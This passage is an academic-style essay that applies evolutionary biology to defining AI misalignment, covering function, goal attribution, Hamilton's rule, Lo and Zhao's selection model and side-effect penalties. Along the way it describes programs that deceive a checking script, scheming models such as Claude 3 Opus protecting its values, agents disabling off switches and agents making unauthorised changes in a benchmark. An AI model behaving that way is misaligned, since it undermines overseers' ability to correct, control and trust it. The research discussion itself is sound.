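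If selection in computers does create functions, specification gaming, usually judged a failure, counts as success once selection has favoured it for long enough. Karl Sims's fitness function favoured tall bodies that fell over, so on this view falling over became their function, and a creature that stayed upright would have been malfunctioning. Charles Ofria's digital organisms similarly acquired the function of playing dead in his test.

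Malfunction also includes many failures that nobody would call misalignment. A heart that stops is broken, and so is a copy of the program that crashes. Carlsmith's definition separates misalignment from incompetence, and most malfunctions resemble incompetence. People who worry about misaligned AI often worry that it will be very good at doing something they don't want, which is closer to the tapeworm than to the failing heart.

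A concept from psychiatry could narrow the definition. Jerome Wakefield, whose work Garson discusses, defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", so a failure of function counts only if it also does harm. A similar definition of misalignment would exclude a harmless crash. It would still fail to cover the tapeworm, which does harm without malfunctioning, and it would need a separate account of harm, because the history of selection doesn't determine what is harmful.

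To apply the original definition to the copying program, we need to know which of its effects helped it spread. Storing results helped by speeding up one department's work, which made people there less likely to restart their machines. Neander describes a similar chain of effects in an imaginary population of antelopes, where a change in haemoglobin improved oxygen uptake, which let the animals reach higher ground and richer pasture. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. By the same reasoning, storing results and speeding up that department's work are both functions of the copying program.

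Occupying other departments' memory is also one of the program's functions, because that is how it stores the results. The slow and failed jobs there are a side effect, like the heart's thumping, because they did not help the program spread. By this definition, a copy that fills the memory is not misaligned, but one that lost the ability to store results would be, even if this freed memory that people needed.

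So although function doesn't depend on anyone's intentions and a system can fail to perform it, the cases that people have reason to care about aren't failures of function. A copy that slowed down work in the department that benefits would be malfunctioning, but only because the people there affect which copies survive by deciding when to restart their machines. Nobody in the other departments has had such an effect.

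The university's administrators would gain some influence over the program's functions by enforcing their rule about memory. If only recent selection counts, releasing memory on request could eventually become one of those functions, and a copy that kept its memory would be malfunctioning. But if selection favoured copies that released memory only while the checking script was running, deceiving the script would be their function, and a copy that also released memory at other times would be malfunctioning.

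## Goals attributed to the evolved system itself

Fitness and function both depend on what happened to a system's ancestors. Another option is to ask what the system itself pursues now, whatever selection favoured. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman call this the agent incentive. Using it requires a way to identify the system's goal, and the obvious shortcut is to infer it from selection. If evolution promotes fitness, perhaps evolved creatures are trying to be fit.

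### Carrying out adaptations

In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides argue against explaining behaviour as an attempt to maximise fitness in present conditions, as some of their colleagues did. Robin Dunbar, for example, had suggested that the varied social strategies within a species might all express one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

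Tooby and Cosmides think organisms behave as they do because of mechanisms that selection built in past environments, not because they follow a rule to maximise fitness. Except by coincidence, this behaviour still promotes fitness only if the present resembles the past in the ways the mechanisms rely on. They compare the match between behaviour and fitness to the match between the coastlines of Africa and the Americas, a pattern that needed explaining until geologists discovered plate tectonics.

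They blame the mistake on people's fondness for explaining things by purposes. Physicists say a muon "wants to decay", which is harmless as long as they remember it's a metaphor. The metaphor is harder to notice with behaviour because some psychological mechanisms really do seek goals. These mechanisms represent a state of the world internally and use feedback to bring it about. Evolution also involves feedback, so people confuse the two and conclude that evolution's "goal" must be the organism's goal.

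The best-known version of this view is that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes it in an essay on Read the Sequences and applies it to taste. Human taste buds suited ancestors who ate apples and roast rabbit and often nearly starved. People now have the same taste buds but live with cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

On this view, organisms can still have goals. A person may well seek sweetness, but knowing that a taste for sweetness once promoted fitness doesn't tell us whether they do.

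### A forager whose goal is ambiguous

An animal might forage where all sweet foods are nourishing and no other foods are. Offered a sweet fruit and a bland leaf, it might take the fruit nine times out of ten. The goals "seek sweetness" and "seek nourishment" predict the same choices. There are three ways to investigate which goal the animal has.

One is to watch what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. They first write the candidate goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. For every level of success the system could achieve, they then find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This gives them a set of predictions that covers clumsy agents as well as perfect ones.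 Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better the best of these predictions does than random guessing:

MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

p is one of the predictions, d is a decision, s is what the system observes before deciding, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

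In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the side with cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 80%, so its average log score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A prediction of 50% for each side scores log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference between the two scores, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG, because the measure in its basic form doesn't distinguish between pursuing an outcome and avoiding it.

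By the same calculation, the forager scores 0.37 both for seeking sweetness and for seeking nourishment. The scores have to be equal because every option that ranks higher for sweetness also ranks higher for nourishment. Watching the animal for longer in the same surroundings wouldn't help distinguish the two goals.

The measure also does not reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect one variable only through another, the system will seem at least as directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. Suppose storing results helps the copying program spread only by speeding up one department's work. The program will then seem at least as directed towards speeding up that work as towards making copies, even if it has no goal.

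Researchers can also investigate a system's goals by examining its internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for doing this. A system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a system with a bad goal may behave well when that serves the goal. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which test for information in a model's internal states.

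A physiologist might find that the forager's sugar receptors trigger swallowing and that nothing in its brain responds to what the food does for its body. She could then predict that it would keep eating a sweet food that didn't nourish it, even if no such food existed yet. If she found instead that its appetite for a food faded when the food failed to nourish it, she would predict that it would stop. Examining the mechanism can therefore show whether the forager's goal is sweetness or nourishment, which its behaviour in the old environment can't.

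But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that internal evidence also needs interpretation. It cites a study in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it had learned from a sparse or a dense loss function. They took sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness, so their classifiers detect goals only if that assumption is right. The paper concludes that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system and is not an objective measure. The forager's sugar signal is similarly open to interpretation, because it could mean "sweet" or "nourishing", and philosophers have a similar disagreement about what a frog's visual signal means. But the physiologist can predict what the forager will eat without settling this.

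The remaining method is to ask what selection would have favoured. Mallen and Shlegeris developed it for AI in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. To predict which patterns will control the model's behaviour after training, they draw a graph of what a pattern's actions cause and ask how strongly those actions help the pattern keep its influence.

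They find three kinds of motivation that do this as well as possible in a simple model of training:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence.
- Schemers want something that influence would later help them get, such as a huge number of paperclips, so they cooperate with training for now.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering a reviewer, that together earn full reward.

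All three behave identically in training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that they matter because they can lead to very different behaviour once the model is in use.

Mallen and Shlegeris's model favours a desire for sweetness and a desire for nourishment equally in the forager. It would also favour a desire for descendants in an animal clever enough to see that eating helps it have them. To choose among these motives, Mallen and Shlegeris appeal to considerations other than selection, such as which motive is simpler or quicker to act on. Speed might favour sweetness, since the tongue detects sugar at once and nourishment takes hours. But this is only a reason to expect one motive more than another. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real systems to have the fittest possible motives, partly because training can't reward behaviour that an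 AI model never tries. So many current models probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have been rewarded.

### When a sweet, empty food appears

Suppose a new berry that tastes as sweet as the old fruit but contains no nourishment spreads into the forager's habitat. Half of the forager's choices are still between fruit and leaf, and the other half are now between berry and leaf. The forager still takes the sweet option nine times out of ten.

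The animal's score for seeking sweetness is still 0.37 per choice. Its score for seeking nourishment falls to 0.18, because someone who thinks it wants nourishment can only guess which it will choose when neither the berry nor the leaf has any. A choice between berry and fruit would be another good test, since only an animal that wanted nourishment would have reason to prefer the fruit.

However, eating the first few berries is weak evidence that the forager wants sweetness rather than nourishment. An animal that wanted nourishment would also eat them, because everything sweet had nourished it before. Its behaviour can distinguish the two goals only after it has had a chance to learn that the berries don't nourish it. If it can't learn this, "it wants sweetness" and "it wants nourishment and thinks sweet things provide it" may continue to predict the same behaviour.

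Mallen and Shlegeris describe the same ambiguity in AI. Suppose a coding model loses reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Further training might make the model want to hardcode answers, or make it believe that its developers want this. Developers could try to find out which by convincing the model that they don't want hardcoded answers and seeing whether it stops.

Looking inside the forager is still useful, because if it stops eating the berries, the physiologist may be able to tell whether it responded to the lack of nourishment or just got tired of the taste.

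Current selection is less informative about this animal. If berries become common, foragers that avoid them will probably leave more offspring, so later generations may seek nourishment more directly. But the forager eating the berry has the mechanisms it inherited, and as Tooby and Cosmides point out, ongoing selection produces future adaptations and can't explain present ones.

| Evidence | Before the berry | After the berry |
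|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both goals score 0.37 | The scores can differ, but only tell the goals apart if the forager could learn that berries are empty |
| Mechanism | May show which foods it would keep eating | May show why it eats or refuses berries |
| Selection | Favours both goals equally; speed or simplicity may favour one | Suggests which descendants will spread, not what this forager wants |

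AI researchers have seen a similar case. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that language models would make so crude a mistake, because they learn from much broader data. That seems right for keys and chests, but broad data is less reassuring when two goals match across nearly all of it. The forager also had plenty of experience before the berry arrived, and none of it could distinguish sweetness from nourishment.

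### Whether current AI has goals

Maarten Boudry, who argues that people are currently breeding AI, thinks much of the talk about AI goals rests on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across contexts and come with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, which involve no such urge. Boudry thinks current AI has goals only in the second sense.

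Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. By contrast, a moth whose wings deceive predators has no idea what it is doing, but its genes become more or less common depending on whether the deception works. When a model seems to deceive or blackmail people, Boudry attributes this largely to its ability to continue a story, because it learned from text by people who do such things. For deception to count as evolved, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations.

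Eric Drexler reaches a similar view in *The Resource Frame* (2026) by looking at what selection acts on. An organism that fails to maintain itself can't pass anything on, so survival and reproduction shape all its abilities. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for task performance, and an individual system can perform well without preserving itself. Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as if they had goals, including survival, because they imitate people, but he argues that these learned patterns depend on context and are easier to change than an organism's basic drives.

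Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that deception is dangerous whether it evolved or came from training, because it gives a system leverage over people. This could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Boudry answers that training produces only the appearance of deception, with no selfish goal behind it, although he admits that the appearance can be worrying enough. This doesn't really answer their point, because a system gains leverage when people believe something false, whether or not the falsehood serves any interest of the system's own.

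Boudry's claim about propagation also conflicts with his argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that deception currently harms an AI's prospects. He reasons that companies retrain deceptive models and select against deception in later releases, but companies can only act on deception they notice. A deceptive pattern that escapes notice is more likely to survive, so its future does depend partly on how well it deceives. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that testing by developers could favour competent schemers in this way. Boudry could reply that the surviving pattern is in the model's parameters and isn't a unified agent, but he is willing to say that the moth's genes have interests, and they aren't unified agents either.

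A goal also probably doesn't require that the system still has something to gain or lose. A man who has had a vasectomy and has no living relatives still gets hungry, although eating can no longer help his genes spread. His hunger still has a goal because eating helped his ancestors spread theirs. The better question about AI is therefore whether training has played a role comparable to natural selection, and on that question Drexler's argument is stronger than Boudry's. Training clearly can produce goal-directed behaviour, but it needn't produce a drive to survive that organises everything else.

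Others defend talk of AI goals on practical grounds. Séb Krier, who works at Google, criticised the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, for assuming that advanced AI must be a unified entity with drives of its own. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replies that developers at leading AI companies also talk about AI systems' motivations, because this is useful for predicting behaviour. Boudry objects that there are other ways to make sense of what AI does, and that the group has missed Krier's point about whether any one system's goals are coherent enough to treat it as a single agent.

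Attributing a goal to a system can help predict its behavior if the goal is specific enough. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of an AI that cheats on coding tasks. If the AI cheats because it wants reward, a more capable version may find new ways of getting reward, perhaps by manipulating people. If it has only a collection of habits tuned to its training tasks, then according to the post it is much less likely to pursue unprecedented strategies. Saying only that the AI "has goals" doesn't distinguish these cases.

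Much of this dispute is about what "goal" means. If a goal must be an evolved drive for self-preservation, there is little reason to think current AI has any. If a goal is anything people can usefully attribute to a system to predict its behavior, which is all Dung's definition of alignment requires, some AI systems already have goals. The sides also have a factual disagreement about how stable these goals are across contexts, and the evidence is mixed. Mallen and Shlegeris report that the language model Claude 3 Opus schemes to protect its animal welfare values in some contexts and its harmlessness values in others, but rarely schemes in general. This could mean that its goals change with the context, as Boudry and Drexler would expect, or that it always has both goals and acts on each only when the occasion arises.

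### Judging a goal

Even if everyone agreed that the forager wants sweetness, they couldn't say whether it was misaligned without choosing something else to compare that goal with, because a goal can't differ from itself. Wanting sweetness does differ from seeking nourishment, for example. If the forager fails to get what it wants, perhaps by overlooking a ripe fruit, it is incompetent rather than misaligned, like the chess program that tries to win and loses.

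People can also define a goal so narrowly that a system's mistakes count as successes. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the list of candidate goals is long enough. A forager that misses the fruit, for example, would count as having the goal of missing it. The researchers avoid this by measuring goals only over outcomes in the world, excluding the system's own actions.

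A system's goal could instead serve as the standard for a different system, such as a descendant. If an early version of the copying program had the goal of storing results and a later version's only goal is to occupy memory, the later version has departed from its ancestor's goal. People could record the early goal in advance, and a descendant could fail to share it, even if nobody designed either program. But people may have no reason to care about the ancestor's goal. If the early version's goal was to fill all the memory it could reach, a descendant that left room for other people's jobs would count as misaligned.

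A goal is therefore something to judge, as in Dung's definition and in Ngo and Bales's, and the standard for judging it has to come from elsewhere. Knowing the goal is still useful. If the university's administrators arranged things so that storing results no longer sped up anyone's work, and the program kept storing them, they would have good evidence that it wasn't trying to help the department or stop people from restarting the machines. It would be carrying out an adaptation, and they could expect it to do the same on any new computers they bought. They still wouldn't know whether it was wrong for the program to take the memory. The people whose jobs failed would have lost just as much if the program had no goal at all.

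## Help and conflict measured in reproduction

The people in the slowed departments lose time whatever the program's goals are, so perhaps the standard should concern a system's effects on others and ignore its goals. Evolutionary biologists already judge behaviour this way. They measure help and harm by the effect on the number of offspring, so they can call a bacterium helpful or selfish without supposing that it intends anything.

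### Help, selfishness and cheating

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out a classification that the biologist W. D. Hamilton began in 1964. It covers any behaviour that changes the number of offspring left by the individual performing it (the actor) and by another individual (the recipient).

| | Recipient leaves more offspring | Recipient leaves fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actor leaves more | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
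| Actor leaves fewer | Altruism | Spite |

West and colleagues count a behaviour's effects on reproduction over a whole lifetime, so helping another is a mutual benefit, not altruism, if it reduces the actor's reproduction at first but increases it overall. They reserve "cooperation" for behaviour that selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephant dung benefits dung beetles, but elephants would produce it anyway, so this isn't cooperation. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste aren't cooperating either, unless one has evolved to produce more waste because its better-fed partner then produces more in return. A cheater contributes nothing, or less than its share, but can still benefit from what others contribute.

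These definitions don't require a designer or an objective for selection as a whole. They also handle a case that function couldn't, that of the tapeworm. Its hooks do what selection kept them for, so the tapeworm isn't malfunctioning, but it is selfish if attaching itself lets it leave more offspring while its host leaves fewer.

Altruism is harder to explain, because selection should remove a trait that makes its carriers leave fewer offspring. Hamilton's answer was that relatives share genes. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if

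rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the actor gives up, b the number the recipient gains, and r their relatedness, a measure of genetic similarity. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to feed a relative's brood, and four more of the relative's chicks survive. If the relative is a full sibling, rb is ½ × 4 = 2, which exceeds the cost of 1. If it is a cousin, rb is only ⅛ × 4 = 0.5. Selection therefore favours helping the sibling but not the cousin.

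People and computer programs aren't relatives, so a program that reduces its own reproduction to help people needs some other benefit in return. *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics* extends Hamilton's reasoning to help between species and similarly concludes that such help gains nothing unless benefits return to the helper.

### Parts that work against the whole

Conflict within a single body can be measured in the same way. A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing to each offspring, but some genes increase their own chance. One example is the t haplotype, a stretch of chromosome in house mice. A male with one copy often passes it to more than 90% of his offspring, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Males with two copies either do not survive or are sterile.

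In an invented example, a male without a distorting gene has ten offspring, and an ordinary gene he carries in one copy reaches five of them on average. A male with one copy of a distorting gene has only eight offspring, but the gene reaches 90% of them, or 7.2 on average. The gene spreads even though males that carry it have fewer offspring. Biologists can therefore say that it works against the animal, and can check this by counting offspring.

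Cancer is a conflict of the same kind between a cell and a body. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how a mutation can make a cell keep dividing despite signals to stop. The cell's descendants multiply and harm the body. Most cancers die with their host, but a few spread from one host to another and now evolve as lineages of their own. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) cites examples in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish.

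For a part to work against a whole in this sense, the whole must leave offspring. In an experiment that Rainey describes, researchers filled 60 wells with equal numbers of red bacteria and slightly faster-growing green bacteria. Every 48 hours they kept 30 communities and used two small samples from each to start the next 60. Green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds when the researchers chose the 30 at random, but the mixture survived when they kept the communities closest to an even mixture.

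The green bacteria grew faster in both versions. In the first, this did not affect which communities left descendants. In the second, a green lineage that outgrew its neighbours ruined its community's chances of leaving descendants, so selection among lineages conflicted with selection among communities. The researchers had created that conflict by choosing which communities to keep, whereas cancer harms a body without anyone making such a choice.

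### When selection favours AI that helps people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses reproduction to define alignment, without reference to what an AI wants. In its model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, instances that share a heritable policy form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. An instance that takes the aligned action provides a service to humans but replicates less as a result, while a self-directed instance puts all its resources into replication. A lineage's type, f_A, is the share of its instances that take the aligned action.

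Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every instance at once, and humans may restore some of them. The model uses these quantities:

- p is the probability of a shock in each generation.
- m is the number of offspring a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation, and c is the fraction of this that an aligned instance gives up.
- h_H is the number of extra offspring that human restoration provides after a shock, and h_A is the number that an instance leaves after a shock without human help.
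- B is a reward that humans give in normal generations, as a fraction of m.
- s is the probability that humans help an aligned instance. They help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

Average offspring are then as follows.

| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | x_a1 = s h_H + h_A | x_a2 = m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | x_b1 = (1 − s)h_H + h_A | x_b2 = m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

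After a shock, a lineage grows by the factor g_1 = f_A x_a1 + (1 − f_A) x_b1, which is the average over its two kinds of instance. Its factor in a normal generation, g_2, is the same average of x_a2 and x_b2. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

I_A(f_A) = p log g_1 + (1 − p) log g_2.

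Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives f_A*, the share that maximises this, when humans can restore something (h_H > 0). The theorem uses r = 2s − 1, which measures how strongly human help favours aligned instances.

- If s = ½, then f_A* = 0.
- If s > ½ and rB ≥ c, then f_A* = 1.
- If s > ½ and rB < c, then f_A* = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r, cut off at 0 and 1.

When s = ½, humans help both kinds of instance equally, so both leave ½h_H + h_A offspring after a shock. In a normal generation, the aligned instance leaves mc fewer than the other kind. Nothing offsets this loss, so lineages with fewer aligned instances outgrow the rest. The service might make humans richer or more numerous, and so better able to support AI, but lineages that contributed nothing would share that benefit too. Selection therefore favours alignment only if people direct more of their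 help to aligned instances.

Lo and Zhao point out that the condition rB ≥ c resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness. If alignment reduces an instance's offspring by 10% and the reward increases them by 20%, the condition holds only if humans help aligned instances at least 75% of the time, because r is then 0.5 and rB = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The remaining case is less obvious, because alignment can survive even when it doesn't pay in normal generations. Suppose shocks come once in 20 generations on average (p = 0.05), alignment costs 10% (c = 0.1), and humans give no rewards (B = 0). They restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones (s = 1), and lineages can't restore themselves (h_A = 0). Two of the three terms vanish, leaving

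f_A* = p/c = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

Selection favours a lineage in which half the instances help people. We can see why by following several lineages of equal size through 20 generations with one shock.

| Aligned share | Final size, compared with a fully aligned lineage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.40 |
| 75% | 1.26 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The fully self-directed lineage dies out in the shock. The fully aligned one comes through it intact but pays the whole cost of alignment in the other 19 generations. The aligned half of a mixed lineage works like an insurance policy. (This depends on instances choosing independently. If a whole lineage had to act as one, selection would normally favour all or nothing.)

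The insurance loses value if people target their help less accurately. If s falls from 1 to 0.9, the favoured share drops to about 38%, and it is zero when s is below about 0.74. The insurance also loses value as AI becomes more self-reliant. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours no alignment once a lineage can restore itself about 53% as well as humans can restore it.

Selection can also favour some alignment, but too little to benefit humans. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down. If each self-directed instance does twice as much harm as an aligned one does good, the human population grows more slowly with a half-aligned AI population than it would without AI. Anyone who uses this model as a standard must therefore decide whether to judge single actions or their combined effect.

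### Humans and AI as one individual

Lo and Zhao treat humans and AI as two populations. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that the two might become a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could provide this individual's reproduction and energy, and AI could serve as its information hub.

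Rainey's 2023 paper describes how people and AI systems might start to reproduce together, so that selection could act on the pair. A law could require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Inheritance would then play the role that targeting plays in Lo and Zhao's model, because an AI that helped its owner raise more children would leave more copies of itself, while competing AIs would gain nothing.

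Conflict would then mean that one partner reproduced in ways that harmed the pair. An AI that spread to strangers' devices while neglecting its owner's family would resemble a transmissible cancer. Rainey also asks whether a child should inherit AI from one parent or both. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, usually come from one parent. Rainey expects that inheriting them from both would cause conflicts that harm the offspring.

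The human could also be the part that works against the whole. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes hypothetical companies whose routines are stored in portable AI systems, which set up similar companies elsewhere and keep the staff who comply. An employee who refused to follow a cruel but profitable routine might reduce the number of descendant companies, and by this measure would be the cancer. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg, in the institute's summary, says that such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening from an evolutionary perspective, since many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy. That may be true, but the people who lost their autonomy would have reason to judge the change by another standard.

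### Two objections to the measure

Lo and Zhao define alignment as a service that reduces the AI's replication, so a system that helped people without replicating less wouldn't count as aligned. This seems backwards. People would usually prefer help that doesn't reduce the AI's replication, because competition is less likely to eliminate it.

The best reply is that Lo and Zhao need the cost for the puzzle they want to solve, but a standard for alignment doesn't need it. Costless help is easy to explain, because if c were zero, selection would favour full alignment even when help was only slightly targeted. West and colleagues' classification doesn't require a cost either, since it counts help that benefits both sides as a mutual benefit. Their narrower definition of cooperation would still exclude help that is only a by-product, but someone who just wants to know whether a system helps people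 can ignore why the help evolved. This reply answers the objection, but it means giving up Lo and Zhao's definition as worded.

Reproduction is also a poor measure of human good. People who choose to have fewer children aren't worse off for it, and a society can grow while its members suffer. Rainey imagines a society organised like a beehive, with a single reproductive line and everyone else as sterile workers. It could be very good at producing similar societies, but Rainey calls the prospect "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people now.

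A defender could treat reproduction as a minimum standard. Almost everyone would count human extinction as a disaster, so a system that drives the population towards zero fails on nearly any view, and counting people is easier than measuring how well they live. This is reasonable for catastrophes but useless for smaller harms. A better reply is that the first theorem doesn't depend on human reproduction. It requires only a service to humans, which one could measure in health, income or hours of work saved. The mathematics would stay the same, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a service, because the standard would no longer come from biology.

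### Applying the measure to the copying program

Losing a week of results to the copying program is very unlikely to change how many children a researcher has, so the program neither helps nor harms anyone if we measure its effects in human offspring. It also isn't like a cancer in the university's network, because the network doesn't produce offspring networks. The program can be selfish towards other copies of itself when it takes memory they need, but that isn't what bothers the staff.

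If we instead measure the program's effects in hours of work, compared with how the work would have gone without it, its relationship with one department is mutually beneficial and its relationship with the others is selfish. Its behaviour towards the first department resembles cooperation, since selection favoured storing results partly because this helped the people there. These judgements are more useful than a count of children, but they don't give a single verdict unless somebody decides how to weigh one department's gain against another's losses.

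Lo and Zhao's reasoning does help explain why the program treats the two groups so differently. The department that benefits rewards helpful copies, without knowing it, by leaving its machines running. In the other departments, a copy that releases memory lasts no longer than one that keeps it, as when s = ½. Selection will therefore not favour releasing memory there, however much the staff need it, until they do something that makes a copy's survival depend on releasing it.

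## Side-effect norms and the choice of baseline

The staff would object to losing memory whatever the program was for, and a count of offspring doesn't measure their loss. AI safety researchers have proposed judging such losses more directly, by comparing the world after a system acts with the world as it would otherwise have been. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the system was supposed to do.

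The researchers were thinking of designed agents. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. For example, a robot crossing a room might break a vase that it could have walked around. Designers can't list every such object in advance, so they want a general penalty for disrupting the world.

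Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s the state the agent has brought about, s′ a baseline state, d a measure of how far s deviates from s′, and β the weight of the penalty. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and its large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase don't.

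An undesigned system has no task, so r disappears. People can still calculate d and set a limit on it, but they can no longer excuse a side effect as necessary for the task.

### Two measures of change

Krakovna and colleagues' own choice for d is relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world. The reachability of a state x from a state s, written R(s; x), is the highest expected value of γ^N that any way of behaving can achieve. N is the number of steps needed to get to x, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The deviation is then the average loss of reachability over all the states in S, the set of possible states:

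d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

In an invented example, a room has ten possible states, and the vase is intact in five of them. The agent could reach all ten before it broke the vase and can now reach only the five in which the vase is broken. If γ is 1, every reachable state scores 1, so d is 0.5. If γ is 0.99, damage that the agent can repair also adds to d, because a state 20 steps away scores only 0.82.

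A simpler rule would penalise the agent only when it can't return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues show why this fails, using an agent that must push a box out of its way. Wherever the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the other side and can't restore the original layout, so this rule penalises every push equally. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into a corner than for pushing it beside a wall, because a box in a corner is stuck permanently while one beside a wall can still move along it. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer, safer route.

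Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea as attainable utility preservation. They measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. If three goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing and 7, 6 and 5 after the action, the penalty is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. Turner and colleagues can divide this by the total after doing nothing, here 20, which gives 0.2. They then multiply the result by a weight and subtract the product from the task reward.

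The third goal became easier to achieve, but the change still adds to the penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In their experiments, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch.

They also found that the auxiliary goals didn't have to resemble what the designers cared about. As few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects. This suggested that people might protect what they value without having to describe it.

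### From small grids to office software

Both papers tested their measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible in a realistic environment. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that existing measures require observable states, but advanced agents can work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe.

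Researchers have since borrowed parts of the measures more often than they have applied them whole. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their environment. This preservation objective is one of five in strict order of priority, below deference to humans, a working off switch and truthfulness, but above the task. The calculation uses "doing nothing" only as a reference point, and the agent can't choose it as an action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers.

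According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by language-model agents when evaluating a system. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a recent example, tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed in advance which changes the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket about it. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the user's goal.

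This benchmark avoids imagining a world in which the agent did nothing, but only by relying on intent again. It measures whether agents stayed within their permissions, not whether they did harm. Nobody has given the copying program any permissions, so every change it makes would count as unauthorised, including those that speed up people's work. Because an undesigned system can't meet this standard, its failure to do so is uninformative.

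### What a population under selection has

The original measures require an agent, a set of actions, a way of doing nothing and a choice of what to measure. It isn't obvious that the copying program has any of these.

The agent could be a single copy or the whole lineage. If one copy vanished, another would soon fill its space, so comparing the world with and without that copy would show almost no change. The same is true of every other copy, so adding up these differences would miss nearly all the memory that the lineage takes up. It is therefore better to judge the lineage as a whole.

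But a lineage doesn't choose actions. This matters less than it might seem, because relative reachability compares two states, and Krakovna and colleagues rewrite Turner's measure in the same form. An observer can compare two states of the university's computers without assuming that anything chose between them.

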